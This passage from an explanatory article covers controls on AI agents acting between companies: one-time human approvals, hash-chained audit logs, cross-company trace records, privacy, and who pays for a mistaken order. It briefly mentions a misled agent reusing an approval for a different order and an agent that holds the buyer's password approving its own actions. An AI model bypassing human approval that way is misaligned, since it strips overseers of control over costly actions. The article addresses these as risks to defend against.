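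VERA doesn't send notice of a withdrawal, so the delays in the table still apply. Its proofs also reveal a lot, since they were about two-thirds the size of the complete signed graph, and B and D may not want C to see their other partners. The rule assumes that one valid route is enough, so A needs a different rule if it wants both B and D to approve C's access. A also needs a different rule if an intruder has taken over C, in which case it should cut off C itself, regardless of which routes lead there.

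### Approval at the moment of action

Revocation comes too late for actions that cause harm immediately, so a company can require a person to approve them just before they happen, as B does with orders above $10,000. Reece's requirement R10 sets out what this approval should involve when the approver and the host work for different companies.

The approval has to specify the exact action. For a $14,000 order, it should include the parts, quantity, price, delivery address and the company the agent is acting for. If it recorded only that A's buyer had approved an order that afternoon, a misled agent could use the approval for a different order. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, in which a separate program holds the agent's credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved.

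The buyer must also see the same order that the approval covers. Software can prove which description it was supposed to show, but this doesn't prove that the description appeared on the screen. No signature can prove that the buyer understood it.

The approval requirement must also still apply after delegation. If A's grant requires a person to approve orders above $10,000, a helper agent may receive a stricter threshold of $5,000, but nobody along the chain may remove the requirement. A host that doesn't recognize the requirement must refuse the order. This is the least developed part of R10. Reece lists two outside projects, EMILIA and OASNT, that tie an approval to one action and accept it only once, but neither yet carries the requirement along the whole chain. Reece reports an implementation that covers all ten requirements but hasn't published the details.

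Finally, an approval must work only once. Otherwise A's agent could send the same order twice, and B would ship $28,000 of parts on a signature for $14,000. B should mark the approval as used only when it accepts the order. If a refused order also used up the approval, someone could waste the buyer's approvals by sending orders with one detail wrong. If the connection fails before B replies, A's agent has to find out whether B accepted the first order before it tries again.

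These steps can delay an order. One that the agent prepares at 3 a.m. may wait until the buyer arrives at 8, and if the price has risen by $20 overnight, the buyer has to approve it again. The buyer could avoid a second approval by accepting any price up to $14,200, but that gives the agent some discretion back. Zhou and Zhang also warn that an action can remain in a queue after its approval has been withdrawn, so B should check the approval again before it acts.

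Careless approval is the greater danger, and it becomes more likely as more actions need approval. No one could review every action of an agent that takes 7,200 an hour. If A's agent places only 200 orders a week and five need approval, a buyer can read each one properly. But if 150 need approval, reviewing them at two minutes each takes five hours, and the buyer will probably start approving orders without reading them. A should require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and the approval screen should highlight anything unusual. A buyer who might overlook the address 40 Harbour Road in an order would probably notice a warning that A had never shipped there before.

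R10 also assumes that the agent can't approve its own actions, which B can't rely on if the agent has the buyer's password.

### Joining separate records

If something still goes wrong, an investigator has to work out what happened from records at A, B and C. Reece's requirement R8 is that each company should keep records in which later changes can be detected, and that the companies' records should fit together into one account.

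A common way to expose changes is to include in each entry a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before:

```
h1 = hash("order 771 received, 14:03")
h2 = hash(h1 + "freight booked with C, 14:04")
h3 = hash(h2 + "crate collected, 15:10")
```

If B later changes the time of the order, all three hashes change. B could recalculate them, so the change is detectable only if B has already given a recent hash to somebody else, such as A or the operator of a public log. That party can then show that B's new version doesn't match it.

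Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to connect the records. Each party records its own part, and every record includes a shared trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it. They suggest four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover what people asked for and approved.
- **Action records** cover what the agent did, at the point where the action took effect.
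- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show when permissions began, changed or ended.

In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The user's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault, and the user can't tell which without connected records. Suppose a planner at A asks for part 4410 and B ships part 4401. If A's action record and B's record both show an order for 4401, the mistake happened at A. If A's record shows 4410, the investigator should next check what B received.

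Two optional additions strengthen the records. Attestation provides evidence of what software was running when a party made a record. A transparency log, which parties can add to but not alter, gives a receipt proving that the record existed at a certain time. Neither helps if a company refuses to record what happened or if all the companies involved collude.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed common formats for audit records and a way to pass the shared identifiers through existing standards such as HTTP and OAuth. Kühlewind asked the IETF in May 2026 to hold a meeting on this work. The IETF declined that first request in July but gave AUDIT a session at its San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and three uses, including one for consumers and one for companies that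 set up cloud services. It reserved half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group and ruled out presentations of specific solutions, so a standard probably won't be finished soon. Until then, A, B and C could agree to put A's order number in all their records.

### The people behind the agents

The identifiers that help an investigator could also help someone track a person. Flanagan gives the example of a traveler who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and leaves time for a job interview that the traveler's employer doesn't know about. That request would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites the traveler visited. If several services can recognize the same agent, they could combine what each has learned.

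Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design creates this risk. Their trace identifier could link a user's activity across services, and a host could learn from the delegation record who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. C might then be able to work out how A organizes its purchasing.

One reply is that a host often doesn't need to know who the person is. B needs to know that the agent may order on A's account and that A will pay, but the name of A's buyer adds little. Flanagan similarly argues that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

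The design can also limit what each party sees. An agent can use a different identifier with each service. When a request leaves A, A can replace the names of everyone involved so far with a code that only A can interpret. This protects A's staff, but an investigator then needs A's help, which A may be reluctant to give if the records show that A was at fault. A's contract with B could require A to keep the key and give it to an independent auditor in a dispute.

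Kühlewind and Birkholz would also keep sensitive content out of shared logs by recording only its hash or encrypting it so that only a chosen auditor can read it. A hash alone is weak protection for simple facts. If the record contains only a whole-dollar amount up to $20,000, a competitor can hash all 20,000 possibilities almost instantly to find the match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, though the log would still show that something happened at that time.

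These measures can't hide what the agent tells a service. An airline that receives a request for a flight suited to a medical condition learns about the condition, whatever identifier the agent uses. The agent should therefore send each service only the information that service needs, but current models don't do this reliably.

### A mistaken order that has already shipped

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents at all. Good records can show who did what, but A, B and C still have to settle who pays. Suppose their records show the following:

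| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A notices that its agent is ordering the wrong parts, and withdraws its permission |
| 14:03 | A helper agent orders $9,000 of part 4401. B's status list, from 13:59, still shows its token as valid |
| 14:04 | B downloads a new list that shows the withdrawal, but checks it only against new orders. B books freight with C |
| 15:10 | C collects the crate |
| 16:00 | A phones B |

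Revoking the token again won't bring back the truck, and A has no contract with C, so A has to ask B to turn the shipment around. If B agrees to take the parts back for a 15 percent fee, and freight costs $400 each way, the mistake costs $2,150. If B made the parts specially for A and can't resell them, the whole $9,000 may be lost.

B could have prevented this loss without a live check by waiting five minutes after accepting the order and then checking the list again before booking freight. B's rules never allow it to use a list more than five minutes old, so the second list would be at least as recent as the order and would show any withdrawal that A published before the order arrived. A five-minute delay rarely matters for a shipment of parts, but this method can't protect data that B hands over immediately.

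**Whose record governs?** A US court would weigh A's, B's and C's records along with any other evidence, and wouldn't automatically favor any one company's log. The companies can avoid some disputes by agreeing in advance that each one's record governs what happened on its own side. A's would show what the agent was allowed to do, B's when the order arrived, and C's when the truck left. The companies would also need to synchronize their clocks, because the outcome here depends on a difference of three minutes.

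Existing law does little to help A with the order itself. Under the *Restatement*, withdrawing actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until B can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority still exists. At 14:03, B had no reason to doubt the order. A's better argument is that B had the new list from 14:04 and still shipped the parts an hour later. B could reply that the sale was already binding and that the contract didn't require a second check.

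A might also argue that the order was a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), faulty software at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them. Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a known mistake, the judges considered what the programmer of B2C2's trading software knew and intended when writing it. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers may never have considered an order like this one.

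The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers another route if A and B have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. When an error occurs in transmission, a company that followed the procedure can avoid the error's effect if the other company didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. This could help A if its agent ordered 90 parts and B's system received 900. It probably wouldn't help if the agent chose the wrong part.

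**What the contract could say.** A and B can avoid most of these questions by assigning each loss to the company best placed to prevent it:

| What went wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| A's agent ordered the wrong part before A withdrew permission | A |
| B relied on a list within the agreed age limit and had no later warning | A |
| B used a list that was too old | B |
| B had a newer list that showed the withdrawal and shipped anyway | B |
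| C delivered to the wrong address | C, up to the limit in its contract |

Under these rules, B would pay for the mistaken order. C would still get its $400, because it did what B asked. A might try to recover its own losses from the company that supplied its agent, but software contracts often limit such claims to what the customer paid over the past year.

Insurance is more useful for a large failure than for one crate. A loss of $2,150 may be smaller than the deductible, but an agent that repeats its mistake with 50 suppliers could cost A over $100,000. A cyber policy may not cover this, because many focus on break-ins and A's agent had valid credentials when it started. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI. A should ask its insurer in writing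 whether its policies cover a mistaken order by an authorized agent, and whether they still would if A had already withdrawn the agent's permission.
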